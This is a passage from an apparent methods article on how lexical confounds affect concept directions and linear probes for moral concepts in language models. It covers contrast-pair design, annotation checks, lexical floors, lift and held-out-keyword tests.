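Using a hundred times more data makes the direction built from the balanced set nearly perfect but hardly changes the one built from the fully confounded set. Similarly, a larger sample did not remove the topic term from dictionary scores.

A linear probe can do better than the difference in means because it gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within each side. The Fisher discriminant that Sadeghi and Becker use does this by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. In the model above, this multiplies the keyword's coefficient by

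$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise along $u$ and along $w$, and $v$ is the keyword's own variance within a side, averaged over the two sides. With the keyword in 60 and 40 per cent of texts, $v$ is 0.24. If $\sigma^2$ is also 0.24, the factor is 0.2, and the keyword's contribution to the score falls from 0.8 to 0.16.

This correction needs some positive texts without the keyword or some negative texts with it. Otherwise the keyword doesn't vary within either side, so $v = 0$, the factor is 1, and the discriminant is as confounded as the difference in means. The correction is also hard to apply in full. A covariance matrix for several thousand dimensions has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. A larger $\lambda$ brings the result closer to the plain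 difference in means. In their experiments, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were, so a builder who chooses a direction by its steering effect may give up some of the correction.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls a concept vector entangled when it also encodes a second concept. For example, a vector labelled "striped" can also represent "red" if most of the striped examples are red. A vector's label comes from the dataset and may not fully describe what the vector encodes. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows mathematically that when a method recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture, each steering vector may change all of them, and that undoing the mixture requires pairs that differ in one concept at a time. A keyword swap that changes the concept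 and the word together doesn't meet that condition.

### Directions from seed words

Social scientists computed directions of this kind from static word embeddings before they had large language models. A researcher picks two lists of seed words, such as female and male terms, and subtracts the average vector of one list from that of the other. This is the difference in means, computed on single words instead of texts. A word's cosine with the resulting axis shows which list it is closer to.

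Moral dictionaries have been extended in the same way. Wang and Inbar averaged the vectors for "betray", "treason" and similar words. The vec-tionary, a more elaborate version, is an axis fitted so that its cosines with the eMFD's 3,270 weighted words best match their weights. A text's score is the average cosine of its words with that axis. Any word with an embedding gets a score, even if it isn't on the list, but the method can still mis-score words used in another sense, such as "legal" in "legal certainty".

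In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined how much such measurements depend on the seeds. They collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring social bias. As a test case, they considered whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on romance reviews and on history and biography reviews, then compared six published lists of female terms with a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results for romance but very different ones for history and biography, so the two genres looked alike with some lists and far apart with others. One list began "woman, women, she, her", another "lady, nun, heroine, actress", and a third "baker, counselor, nanny, librarians". All six lists had the same label, although the last one quoted here consists largely of occupations.

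Some lists also contained words related to something else the researchers wanted to measure. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a study using it would find that women are associated with housework partly because those words already refer to women. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", which some texts may mention more often in connection with particular groups. In the notation above, these keywords have $p-q$ above zero for the wrong concept.

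Antoniak and Mimno also shuffled which female word was paired with which male word. This had a large effect on axes computed by principal component analysis, which uses the difference within each pair, but it didn't affect the simple difference in means, since an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. When van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the experiments from the published description, they again found large differences between lists for the same category. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that an axis captures less of the variation when its two lists are similar to each other. The replication confirmed this on Wikipedia and *New York Times* text, but in the book reviews the trend was nearly absent or slightly reversed.

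These studies bring the dictionary problem closer to concept directions, because their measure is a vector computed with the same arithmetic as a concept direction. But the embeddings were static. Antoniak and Mimno expected their results to extend to contextual models but did not test this.

### What context adds

In a language model, the parts $u$ and $w$ vary with context because hidden states do. A direction could respond to "betrayed" in "She betrayed the woman" but not in "Her face betrayed no surprise", which a word count could not do with any choice of weights.

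*AutoLexSteer* compares two ways of building a direction that steers a model from one word to another. The first contrasts lists of clues that point to each word without naming it. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", it contrasts "money, finance, teller, account" with "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The second subtracts the model's input embeddings for the two words. A language model graded how far each direction moved sentence completions towards the target word, from 0 to 2. On sentences that already suggested the target, the clue-based direction averaged 1.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and the embedding difference 0.43. After "The government moved public reserves to the", the clue-based direction produced "bank for safekeeping", while the embedding difference produced "bank of the river", a mistake about word sense much like a dictionary's.

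The clue-based directions also worked on words that weren't used to build them. A direction averaged over five source words scored 0.79 on sentences that suggested one of those words, 0.59 on sentences that suggested a related word left out of the set, and 0.23 on unrelated sentences. The direction therefore does more than match a list of words. The experiment shows that directions can capture word senses, but it is weaker evidence about moral concepts because success here means producing a particular word. The clues are also one-sided vocabulary, since "teller" and "account" appear only on the bank side, even though "bank" appears on neither side.

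Tests with misleading words give another reason to expect more from hidden states than from word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request to a language model needs. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94 per cent correctly on all axes together, against 83 per cent for a classifier that saw only word counts. On 220 requests written with misleading surface cues, the probe's accuracy fell to 60 per cent and the word-count classifier's to 39. The probe clearly used something other than word counts, but it probably also relied on the usual words to some extent, since it lost 34 points when they became misleading.

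Builders can also test a direction by steering with it, which they can't do with a dictionary. Steering gives useful evidence about what the direction does, but it doesn't settle what the direction represents. Adding $u + w$ pushes the model towards both the concept and the keyword, and either push can produce more talk of betrayal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more general problem. In tests of five traits in two models, vectors pointing in clearly different directions had indistinguishable effects on behaviour, so the effects alone could not show which vector, if any, represented the trait.

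### How much of the word remains

If models replaced words with meanings after the first few layers, $w$ would be short in the later layers, and a builder could avoid the problem by using one of them. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues tested this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), using sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor with mostly the original's words but a different meaning. For "She betrayed the woman", the paraphrase might be "She broke the woman's trust" and the distractor "She never betrayed the woman". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

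In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, failures became less frequent in the later layers but did not disappear. Models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning were nearly perfect on one dataset, where the distractors mostly changed a name or other entity. They still performed poorly on a second dataset when only an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom, had changed. This is discouraging for moral concepts, because blame often depends on who betrayed whom.

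Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to recover the input token from its hidden state. The probes did best in the early layers and worst around the middle, then improved somewhat before declining again near the end. The models most often confused shared words with shared meaning in those same middle layers. Someone building a direction therefore can't assume that a layer represents meaning well just because the token is hard to recover there.

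Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found a simpler pattern in 25 models. Linear probes for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", started at 80 to 100 per cent accuracy in English and became less accurate in deeper layers, though large text-generating models kept more of the information. Probes trained on random labels for the same words did almost as well, so much of this accuracy may come from memorising which vectors belong to which word. Contrast sets would still have a vocabulary problem, because memorising the keyword would be enough to separate the two sides.

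Neither study shows that a given concept direction depends on the keyword, because distances between whole hidden states can reflect shared words even when one direction among thousands tracks meaning. To find out what a particular direction responds to, researchers have to trace where its score comes from. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a substitute made of many separate features, most of them inactive on any given text, and traced how the active features contributed to the score.

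Palit and colleagues computed their toxicity direction as a difference in means between 5,000 toxic sentences and 5,000 detoxified ones, taken from pairs in which someone had rewritten a toxic sentence politely. They chose these pairs because both versions have the same topic, so the direction could not rely on topic words. But a polite rewrite usually removes the insult, so the toxic vocabulary appears almost entirely in the toxic sentences.

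The direction depended heavily on that vocabulary. Two features in the model's first layer accounted for most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, and each was active in about half of the prompts. When either was active, the predicted score moved by more than 17 points relative to the threshold between toxic and non-toxic. Predictions based on which features were active correlated with the actual scores at .66 or higher in every layer, and at .86 in the best one.

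For sentiment, by contrast, the same kind of prediction explained at most 23 per cent of the variance in scores, and only 8 per cent at the layer where the probe worked best. Palit and colleagues suggest that judging a film review requires combining information across a sentence, including negation and metaphor, which a list of active features can't capture. They did not test this explanation separately. Their descriptions of the features are also somewhat uncertain, because they call one feature an expletive detector in the toxicity analysis but a sign of the reviewing style in the film reviews, where it was active in 87 of 100.

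Text classifiers that don't use hidden states show a similar contrast. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that classifiers using weighted counts of words and word pairs reach AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but 0.83 for sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" cause errors. People may simply express toxicity with a distinctive vocabulary. A direction that responds to slurs does much of what a filter for offensive language is meant to do.

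Moral concepts are probably closer to sentiment in this respect. Most moral claims in the German manifestos were in plain language, and a direction that depended on moral vocabulary as heavily as the toxicity direction depended on slurs would miss most of them. The toxicity result shows that a difference in means can depend on a few words even in carefully paired data, but we can't infer from it how often moral directions do.

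### The burden of proof

Not all dictionary errors carry over to directions. A direction can assign a high score to a text that contains none of the keywords, and it may make fewer mistakes about word sense, negation and quotation, though the tests with overlapping words suggest it will still make some. The error that carries over most directly comes from words whose use varies with the groups being compared. This error doesn't depend on counting words, because any method that subtracts one group's average from another's will include whatever else differs between the groups.

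The dictionary studies therefore suggest that a direction may succeed because it tracks the keyword, or something the keywords share, rather than the concept. Either would produce high held-out accuracy, but the scores on other texts would differ. If the direction tracks the keyword, "She never betrayed the woman" should score high and a description of someone selling the woman's secrets should score low. If it tracks disloyalty, the order should be reversed.

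It is reasonable to expect the builder to make this comparison, because the builder chose the keywords, has access to the model, and can easily write sentences that separate the keyword from the concept. A reader who sees only an accuracy figure can't make the comparison.

A particular direction may still measure its concept well, as even dictionaries did on some material. In the algebra, a direction from a fully confounded contrast set can still be a good measure if the keyword part is short. If $w$ were half as long as $u$ instead of twice as long, the cosine with the concept would be 0.89 even at $p-q = 1$. The ratio of the two lengths can differ between models, layers and concepts, so the builder has to measure it for the direction in question.

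## Writing and validating the contrast pairs

No later calculation can separate a keyword from the concept if the two are fully confounded, so the builder has to address the confound while writing the texts. This starts with deciding what the concept includes, because that determines which texts belong on each side of the contrast.

### What belongs to the concept

A written definition of the concept settles in advance many cases that a name such as "loyalty" leaves unclear. Breaking a promise to a stranger might count as disloyalty or only as dishonesty, and a text about someone who hides a friend from the police could belong on either side of the contrast.

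*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) includes such definitions in the prompts that tell a language model what texts to write. The definition of emotional harm, a subtype of care, covers mocking, ridicule, belittling and social exclusion. It excludes physical harm, threats, authority roles and relations between groups, which helps keep the texts from also expressing authority or loyalty.

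Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, defined moral judgement by distinguishing it from other kinds of judgement. A difference between two actions is moral if it lies in their effects on other people, and prudential if it lies in the doer's own interests. The difference can also be one of etiquette, aesthetics (how well someone has made or performed something) or epistemics (the quality of someone's reasoning or evidence). Their instructions also cover borderline cases. For example, bad manners that harm the doer's interests count first as etiquette.

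These definitions describe different constructs. A degrading act that affects nobody else isn't a moral matter under Liga and colleagues' definition, but it would fall under sanctity in Moral Foundations Theory. A direction that is a valid measure of one construct could therefore be a poor measure of the other.

The builder also has to decide what should differ between the two sides. In Reblitz-Richardson's 240 single-word pairs, one sentence raises a moral matter and the other doesn't, so "She betrayed the woman" is on the moral side. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 200 pairs in which both sentences raise a moral matter and the moral side has the better conduct, so a betrayal would be on the other side. The first set gives a direction for moral relevance and the second gives one for good versus bad conduct, but either direction could be labeled "moral".

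### Four forms of contrast

Every form of contrast changes something besides the concept. The table compares four that researchers have used for moral concepts.

| Form | Example | What stays the same | What changes along with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word swap | "betrayed" against "greeted" in one sentence | Actors, grammar, most of the topic | The keyword and its valence |
| Context-dependent pair | Lying to protect someone against lying to humiliate them | The main verb and most other words | One or two milder words and their valence |
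| Vignettes | Acts of cruelty against breaches of convention | Sentence format | Topic, vocabulary, seriousness, length |
| Pairs under another standard | Comforting or mocking a child, compared with greeting or avoiding a host | Form, and the fact that one option is better | Topic, vocabulary, seriousness |

Swapping a single word controls well for topic. Both sentences have the same actors and setting, so the direction can't come from one side being about prisons and the other about gardening. But the swapped word also makes the sentence more unpleasant, as "betrayed" does.

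In the 200 context-dependent pairs, Reblitz-Richardson kept the main verb the same and changed one or two words that are fairly mild on their own. The set has 50 pairs of each of four types.

| Type | Moral version | Word in the immoral version |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" | "humiliate" for "protect" |
| Target | "He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry stranger" | "wealthy" for "hungry" |
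| Consequence | "He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister safe today" | "hurt" for "safe" |
| Role reversal | "The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent prisoner from prison" | "guilty" for "innocent" |

"Lied" appears on both sides, so it can't separate them. But "protect" is a more pleasant word than "humiliate", and "safe" than "hurt", so these pairs still confound the concept with valence. Word counts alone separate the two sides somewhat better than chance. The published role-reversal samples rely on changed words, like the other types, and don't exchange anyone's role despite the name.

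Some of the labels are also debatable. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger seems pointless rather than immoral. A judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner has arguably taken a bribe, even if the prisoner is innocent.

A vignette is a short scenario with no near-identical partner. Yu and colleagues started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a standard set that psychologists published in 2015, and had the model gpt-5-mini write more in the same style. This gave them 1,325 vignettes, with 216 to 242 in each of six categories. Five categories describe violations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A new care vignette begins "You see a girl pointing and smirking when a stranger drops their phone". The sixth category, social norms, describes breaches of convention and serves as the comparison. Yu and colleagues took this idea from social domain theory in developmental psychology,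 which separates moral rules from conventional ones.

Vignettes can describe cruelty in many ways, so no single word has to appear in all of them. But the two groups being contrasted can also differ in almost any other way, including length. Yu and colleagues' loyalty vignettes average 14.7 words (standard deviation 1.5) and their social-norm vignettes average 11.9 (standard deviation 1.8), although they call the average lengths comparable. If lengths are roughly normally distributed, a random loyalty vignette is longer than a random social-norm vignette about 88 per cent of the time, and a random care vignette is longer about 81 per cent of the time. A direction built from these texts could partly encode length.

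Yu and colleagues also compared the categories using VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a list of positive and negative words. On its scale from −1 to 1, loyalty averaged 0.21, authority −0.19 and social norms 0.01. They concluded that the foundations are unlikely to share a single direction of negative valence. The scores make it unlikely that the categories all contain an excess of unpleasant words, but a word list is a poor guide to whether the events described are unpleasant. The care vignettes averaged only −0.07 although they describe people being harmed or mocked, and the loyalty vignettes had a positive average although they describe disloyal acts.

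Liga and colleagues address valence more directly by comparing moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, with pairs in which the better option is more polite, prudent, skilful or well reasoned. One epistemic pair contrasts checking a surprising statistic before citing it with trusting it. If a direction responds as strongly to the non-moral pairs as to the moral ones, it probably measures good and bad conduct in general. The two sets still differ in topic and seriousness, since mocking a child is worse than avoiding a host.

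Liga and colleagues later wrote 35 "twins" to hold the topic fixed as well. Each twin is two pairs with the same scenario and the same edit. In 30 of the twins, the two pairs differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, "driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" is a moral matter, while driving off without fastening your own is a prudential one.

The choice of form depends on the claim the builder wants to make. Topic is the main concern when comparing speeches on different subjects, which favours single-word swaps and context-dependent pairs. To claim that a direction is specifically moral, the builder also needs comparison pairs based on a non-moral standard, whatever form the main pairs take.

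### Matching the two sides

Reblitz-Richardson applied five automatic gates to the 200 context-dependent pairs:

- The two sentences differ in length by at most two words.
- Each sentence has 8 to 20 words.
- The sentences share at least 60 per cent of their content words.
- Neither sentence contains any of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder", "torture" and "stole".
- No sentence appears twice in the set.

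To compute the overlap, let $A$ and $B$ be the content words of the two sentences, without words such as "the" and "to":

$$O = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

The six content words in the sentence about lying are "lied", "parents", "protect", "younger", "brother" and "today". Changing one leaves an overlap of 5/6, or 0.83. Changing two gives 0.67, which still passes, but changing three gives 0.50, which fails.

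The overlap rule conflicts with the aim of writing a contrast that isn't lexical. High overlap keeps the topic constant, but it forces the moral difference into one or two words, which then become lexical cues. A contrast spread across the whole sentence would depend less on any one word, but it would break the overlap rule. Reblitz-Richardson needed about five rounds of rewriting to satisfy both requirements and presents the result as a compromise.

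Liga and colleagues tried to partly avoid this problem by writing 80 extra pairs, half of them moral, in which the changed word has no valence of its own, such as "with" and "without" or "before" and "after". The overlap stays high, and the changed word isn't a moral keyword. But "without" can still become a cue if it always appears in the worse version, so a builder should use it in both better and worse versions.

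Liga and colleagues' main pairs are short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. The better and worse versions have the same number of tokens in all 14 models they studied. The moral pairs and the pairs for other standards use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions. To match the groups further, they drew 5,000 random selections from the candidate pairs for the other standards and kept the one closest to the moral pairs in length, edit size and edit position.

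Each phrase then goes into a fixed frame of surrounding text. The frame opens with two sentences that call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad. The phrase comes next, followed by "is morally", leaving the model to supply the next word. Every category uses the same frame, so the frame doesn't distinguish the moral pairs from the others. A second version omits the cue word "morally".

The group's earlier materials controlled form much less tightly. The moral pairs ended in "is morally", while the descriptive controls ended in phrases such as "is typically". Most of the non-moral pairs that the group added later contrasted whole sentences, with an average edit of 7.7 tokens, against 4.2 for the moral pairs. The two versions were equal in length in 15 per cent of the pairs under other standards, against 64 per cent of the moral pairs. A difference between these sets of pairs could come from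 their form as easily as from their content.

### Asking readers what the pairs are about

Automatic rules can't establish that a pair is about morality, and the writer's label is only a hypothesis. Liga and colleagues tested their labels by giving 242 pairs to five annotators, who didn't know the pairs' categories or what the study expected to find. Each annotator saw the pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they chose the better version and said whether the pair judged anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they rated from 0 to 3 how much each of the five standards accounted for the difference between the versions.

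Liga and colleagues set the rule for keeping pairs before collecting any ratings. They kept a pair only if at least four of the five annotators chose the version intended as better and at least four identified the intended class of standard (moral, another standard or none). The median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the rest. They excluded any pair that three or more annotators marked as unclear.

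The rule kept 227 of the 242 pairs: 80 of the 89 moral pairs, 107 of the 113 pairs under other standards, and all 40 descriptive pairs, in which a thing or situation is better or worse and nobody's conduct is judged. The mean moral rating was 2.8 for the retained moral pairs and 0.2 for the retained pairs under other standards. Every annotator gave 61 of those 107 pairs a rating of 0. These ratings are good evidence that the two groups differ as intended. Liga and colleagues fixed the list of retained pairs before they looked at any results, so no model output influenced the selection.

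The annotators agreed on which version was better in the 15 rejected pairs, but a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. They also often read the prudential pairs as partly about evidence. Only 15 of the 37 retained prudential pairs met the stricter test of being clearly prudential. The other 22 can still serve as non-moral comparisons, but they would be a poor basis for a prudence direction.

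The annotators agreed closely on which version was better (Krippendorff's alpha of .977, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on how much worse the other one was (.335). This disagreement makes it difficult to match moral and non-moral pairs on seriousness. The retained pairs are also unusually clear cases, so they provide little evidence about texts that mix several standards, as party manifestos do.

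Yu and colleagues had experts review every generated item. They then asked 39 people, mostly doctoral students, to rate from 1 to 5 how wrong the acts were in a sample of original and generated moral vignettes. The original vignettes averaged 3.45 and the generated ones 3.31, a difference within the study's preset margin for equivalence, so the generated acts seem about as wrong as the original ones. But these ratings don't show whether readers see an act as a matter of care or of fairness. The survey also covered only the moral categories, so it doesn't show whether readers find the social-norm texts less moral.

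Some builders use language models to judge their pairs, as Reblitz-Richardson did to check that the neutral sentences in the single-word pairs were neutral. Liga and colleagues tested three models on the 242 pairs that people had already rated. At least four annotators had agreed on the class of standard for 228 of the pairs, and the models gave the same answer for 224 to 228 of them. But the three models together would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the annotators' ratings ruled out, and these doubtful pairs are the ones a builder most needs to find.

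### How vocabulary gets back in

Builders can accidentally make a set more dependent on vocabulary if they scan only the neutral texts for moral keywords and discard any that contain them. Suppose "unfair" appears in 30 per cent of the texts about fairness and in 10 per cent of the neutral ones, in phrases such as "an unfair coin". The imbalance $p-q$ is 0.2. Filtering only the neutral texts raises it to 0.3, while filtering both sides reduces it to zero. Reblitz-Richardson's 47-word blocklist applies to both sides, though it omits milder words such as "humiliate".

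Keyword filters also miss neutral texts that carry moral content. "She obeyed the woman" has no accusing word in it, but it describes respect for authority. If a share $r$ of the neutral texts express the concept, the difference in means, ignoring noise, becomes

$$d = (1-r)\,u + (p-q)\,w$$

Only the concept's part of the direction shrinks. With a keyword part twice as long as the concept part and $p-q = 0.2$, as in the earlier example, an $r$ of 0.3 lowers the direction's cosine with the concept from 0.93 to 0.87. In an early version of the single-word pairs, Reblitz-Richardson got unstable results for liberty until removing neutral sentences that unintentionally carried moral content.

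Using the same neutral texts for every concept can also make directions for unrelated concepts look alike. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with six non-moral concepts, including tense, sentiment and topic. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.013 when each text had its own matched neutral partner, and 0.53 when all six concepts used the same 40 neutral statements.

Simple algebra gives a similar figure. Let $m_i$ be the average hidden state for concept $i$ and $n$ the average for the neutral pool. Each direction is $m_i - n$, so all of them contain $-n$. If the vectors are at right angles to one another and equally long, the cosine between any two directions is

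$$\frac{\lVert n\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Reblitz-Richardson used trained probes instead of differences in means, so the agreement is only approximate. Yu and colleagues built their directions by comparing each foundation with the same set of social-norm texts, so some of the similarity between those directions may also come from the shared texts.

Language models can write hundreds of pairs quickly, but they may reuse the same few words. In the earlier example, a direction built from 40 unrelated keywords, each used once, had a cosine of 0.95 with the concept. If a model writes 40 pairs with only ten different keywords, four pairs for each, the cosine falls to 0.85.

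In their prompt for emotional harm, Yu and colleagues asked for 120 items, spread evenly over ten everyday themes, such as public transport and online spaces. These themes vary the setting more than the offence. The five samples they published use different verbs, including "smirking", "muttering" and "whispering", but five items are too few to judge the set. A builder can count how many pairs each changed word appears in and, if a word appears in too many, rewrite some of those pairs. Related words, such as different verbs for mockery, should count together, since averaging doesn't remove what they share.

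## Measuring how much the words alone explain

Counting how often each changed word recurs shows a builder which pairs to rewrite. To measure how well those words together separate the two sides, the builder can train a second classifier on only the words in the same texts, with the same labels, and compare its accuracy with the probe's. The word-only classifier's accuracy is the lexical floor.

### Computing the floor

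Reblitz-Richardson computed lexical floors with a unigram TF-IDF classifier. "Unigram" means that it uses single words and ignores their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" look identical to it. TF-IDF, or term frequency–inverse document frequency, turns each text into a list with one number for every word in the vocabulary. In the default version of scikit-learn, the software library that Reblitz-Richardson used, the number for word $t$ in text $x$ is

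$$\text{tfidf}(t,x) = \text{tf}(t,x)\times\left[\ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)}+1\right]$$

where $\text{tf}(t,x)$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $n$ is the number of training texts, and $\text{df}(t)$ is how many of them contain the word. The library then scales each list to length 1. Suppose that 240 of 320 training texts contain "to" and 8 contain "protect". Before scaling, one occurrence of "to" counts 1.29 and one of "protect" counts 4.57. A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, then learns a weight for each word.

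To test the classifier on texts it wasn't trained on, the builder splits the data into five parts, or folds. The classifier trains on four folds and is tested on the fifth, and this repeats until every fold has been tested. Both halves of a pair must go into the same fold. Otherwise the training set might contain "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", labelled moral, while the test set contains its partner, with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The classifier would have learned to associate "parents" and "brother" with the moral label, so it would tend to get the partner wrong. Leaks between training and test data usually inflate accuracy, but this one lowers the floor, which makes the probe look better by comparison.

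The floor should also not depend on which side gets which label. A classifier that is right 30 per cent of the time has found a difference between the two sides but swapped the labels, so Reblitz-Richardson took the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This raises the floor slightly in small samples. On 100 texts, random guessing would score about 0.54 on average rather than 0.5.

Some simple algebra shows what the floor depends on. When both halves of each pair stay together, the words they share appear equally often on each side of the training data and get almost no weight. The classifier can use only the changed words, and only those that also appear in the training pairs. If a share $r$ of the test pairs contain such a word, always on the same side as in training, and the classifier guesses on the rest, the floor is about

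$$F = r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

A floor of 0.86 corresponds to $r = 0.72$, and a floor of 0.63 to $r = 0.26$.

If every pair had its own keyword, the floor would therefore be about 0.5, even if all the keywords were as obvious as "betrayed" and "cheated". TF-IDF treats those two words as unrelated, but a language model gives them similar vectors, so a probe trained on one may detect the other without using context. A builder can check for this with a second baseline, a probe trained on the model's input embeddings. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), a study of grammatical categories, included such a baseline.

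### Lift

Lift is the probe's accuracy minus the lexical floor on the same data:

$$\text{lift} = A_{\text{probe}} - F$$

Reblitz-Richardson measured floors and probe accuracies for four sets of minimal pairs on OLMo-2 1B. The accuracies in the table are averages over the model's 16 layers after 36,000 training steps. The onset is the first checkpoint at which average accuracy reached 0.70.

| Pairs | Lexical floor | Probe accuracy | Lift | Onset (training step) |
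|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, single-word | 0.86 | 0.960 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.976 | 0.18 | 2,000 |
| Moral, context-dependent | 0.63 | 0.769 | 0.14 | 5,000 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 0.774 | 0.18 | 6,000 |

Word counts alone classify 86 per cent of the single-word moral texts correctly. Even a perfect probe could have a lift of only 0.14 on them, which leaves little room to show that it has found anything beyond vocabulary. The context-dependent probe achieved that same lift with an accuracy of 0.769. The single-word probe gained 10 points over word counts, and this gain could come from recognising unfamiliar keywords that resemble familiar ones. Someone who saw only the accuracies would still trust the single-word probe much more than the context-dependent one.

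The two lifts are too close to rank the probes. The context-dependent accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03 across four random splits of the data, and the single-word accuracy came from one split. Readers also need each probe's floor, because the order reverses when the lift is measured as a share of the possible gain. The single-word probe gained 0.10 of a possible 0.14, or 71 per cent, and the context-dependent probe gained 0.14 of a possible 0.37, or 38 per cent.

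The evidence is stronger in the finished model, which trained on far more text. Its best layer classified 85.8 per cent of the context-dependent texts correctly, a lift of about 0.23. Picking the best of 16 layers slightly inflates this figure.

### Transfer to an unseen type of pair

In a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the four types of context-dependent pair and tested it on the fourth, repeating this with each type held out. The held-out type shares almost no changed words with the other three.

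In the finished model, the probe averaged 0.848 on the unseen type, almost as high as when it had trained on all four. Its scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 across the four types. A bag-of-words classifier, which like the floor uses only which words occur, fell to 0.598 on the same test. For the role-reversal pairs, the word-count floor was 0.57, not far above guessing. A probe trained and tested on those pairs scored 0.85, a lift of 0.28 over the floor, and one trained on the other three types scored 0.81 on them.

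The transfer also depended on what the model had learned. The probe scored 0.55 on the unseen types when the model's weights were still random, and about 0.82 by step 9,000 of training.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents moral valence using context. The results rule out a probe that depends mainly on a fixed list of words, but not one that has learned to tell pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Such a probe could transfer from "protect" and "humiliate" to "safe" and "hurt", which a bag-of-words classifier could not do.

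The target pairs are some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. In the two published samples, the person who receives a gift is "hungry" or "shivering" in the moral version and "wealthy" or "bored" in the immoral one. "Hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", so a probe that tracked only the pleasantness of words should get such pairs backwards, yet transfer was at least 0.80 for every type. However, two samples can't represent all 50 pairs, and the events as a whole still differ in pleasantness, since feeding a hungry person is a happier scene than feeding a rich one.

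A general sense of better and worse could also produce the transfer. Liga and colleagues identified attention heads that contribute to a model's preference for the better version of a moral pair. Those heads accounted for the same share of the effect for pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and reasoning as for moral pairs. Passing the transfer test therefore doesn't show that a direction is specifically moral.

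### Random labels, unseen keywords and rewritten sentences

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses control tasks to measure how easily a probe can memorise words. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each distinct word a random label that it kept in every sentence, so "run" might always be labelled 7. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising the words.

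A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the random control task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Scores on the real task alone would not have revealed that the network was much better at memorising. Smaller training sets made the part-of-speech probes more selective.

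A builder could adapt the control to a contrast set by assigning each changed word to a random side and training the same kind of probe on those labels. The words have to appear in both the training and test texts, because no probe can predict a random label for a new word. If the probe does nearly as well with random labels as with real ones, its accuracy on the real labels could come mostly from memorisation.

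Critics have questioned the comparison between the two tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing a label for each word type makes the control too easy, because it removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the language model itself had random weights. The control score therefore depends on how easily words can be identified from the model's representations, as well as on the probe's capacity. This complicates comparisons between probes, but it matters less to someone building a concept direction, who needs to know whether the keyword is easy to recover, whatever the reason.

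A held-out-keyword test addresses the problem more directly. The builder removes every pair that contains a form of "betray" from the training set, tests the direction on those pairs, and repeats this for the other keywords. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) holds out the surrounding text too. Its experiments insert words into harmful prompts and measure how the model's hidden states and refusals change. The prompts and the words are each split into four folds, and the direction for each test is built only from other prompts and other words. In eight models, the shift that an inserted word caused along the direction had a correlation of .32 to .77 with the rise in refusals on 136 held-out insertions. At least 997 of 1,000 random directions did worse.

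That direction generalises to new words, but it still captures only the effect of words, since the experiment changes nothing else. Similarly, a loyalty direction could pass a held-out-keyword test because it responds to accusing words as a class. Paraphrases that avoid accusing words test for this more directly. For example, the builder can replace "She betrayed the woman" with a description of what she did. In an adversarial word swap, the builder breaks the link between the label and a surface feature, such as sentence length, keyword position or a particular function word, and checks whether accuracy falls.

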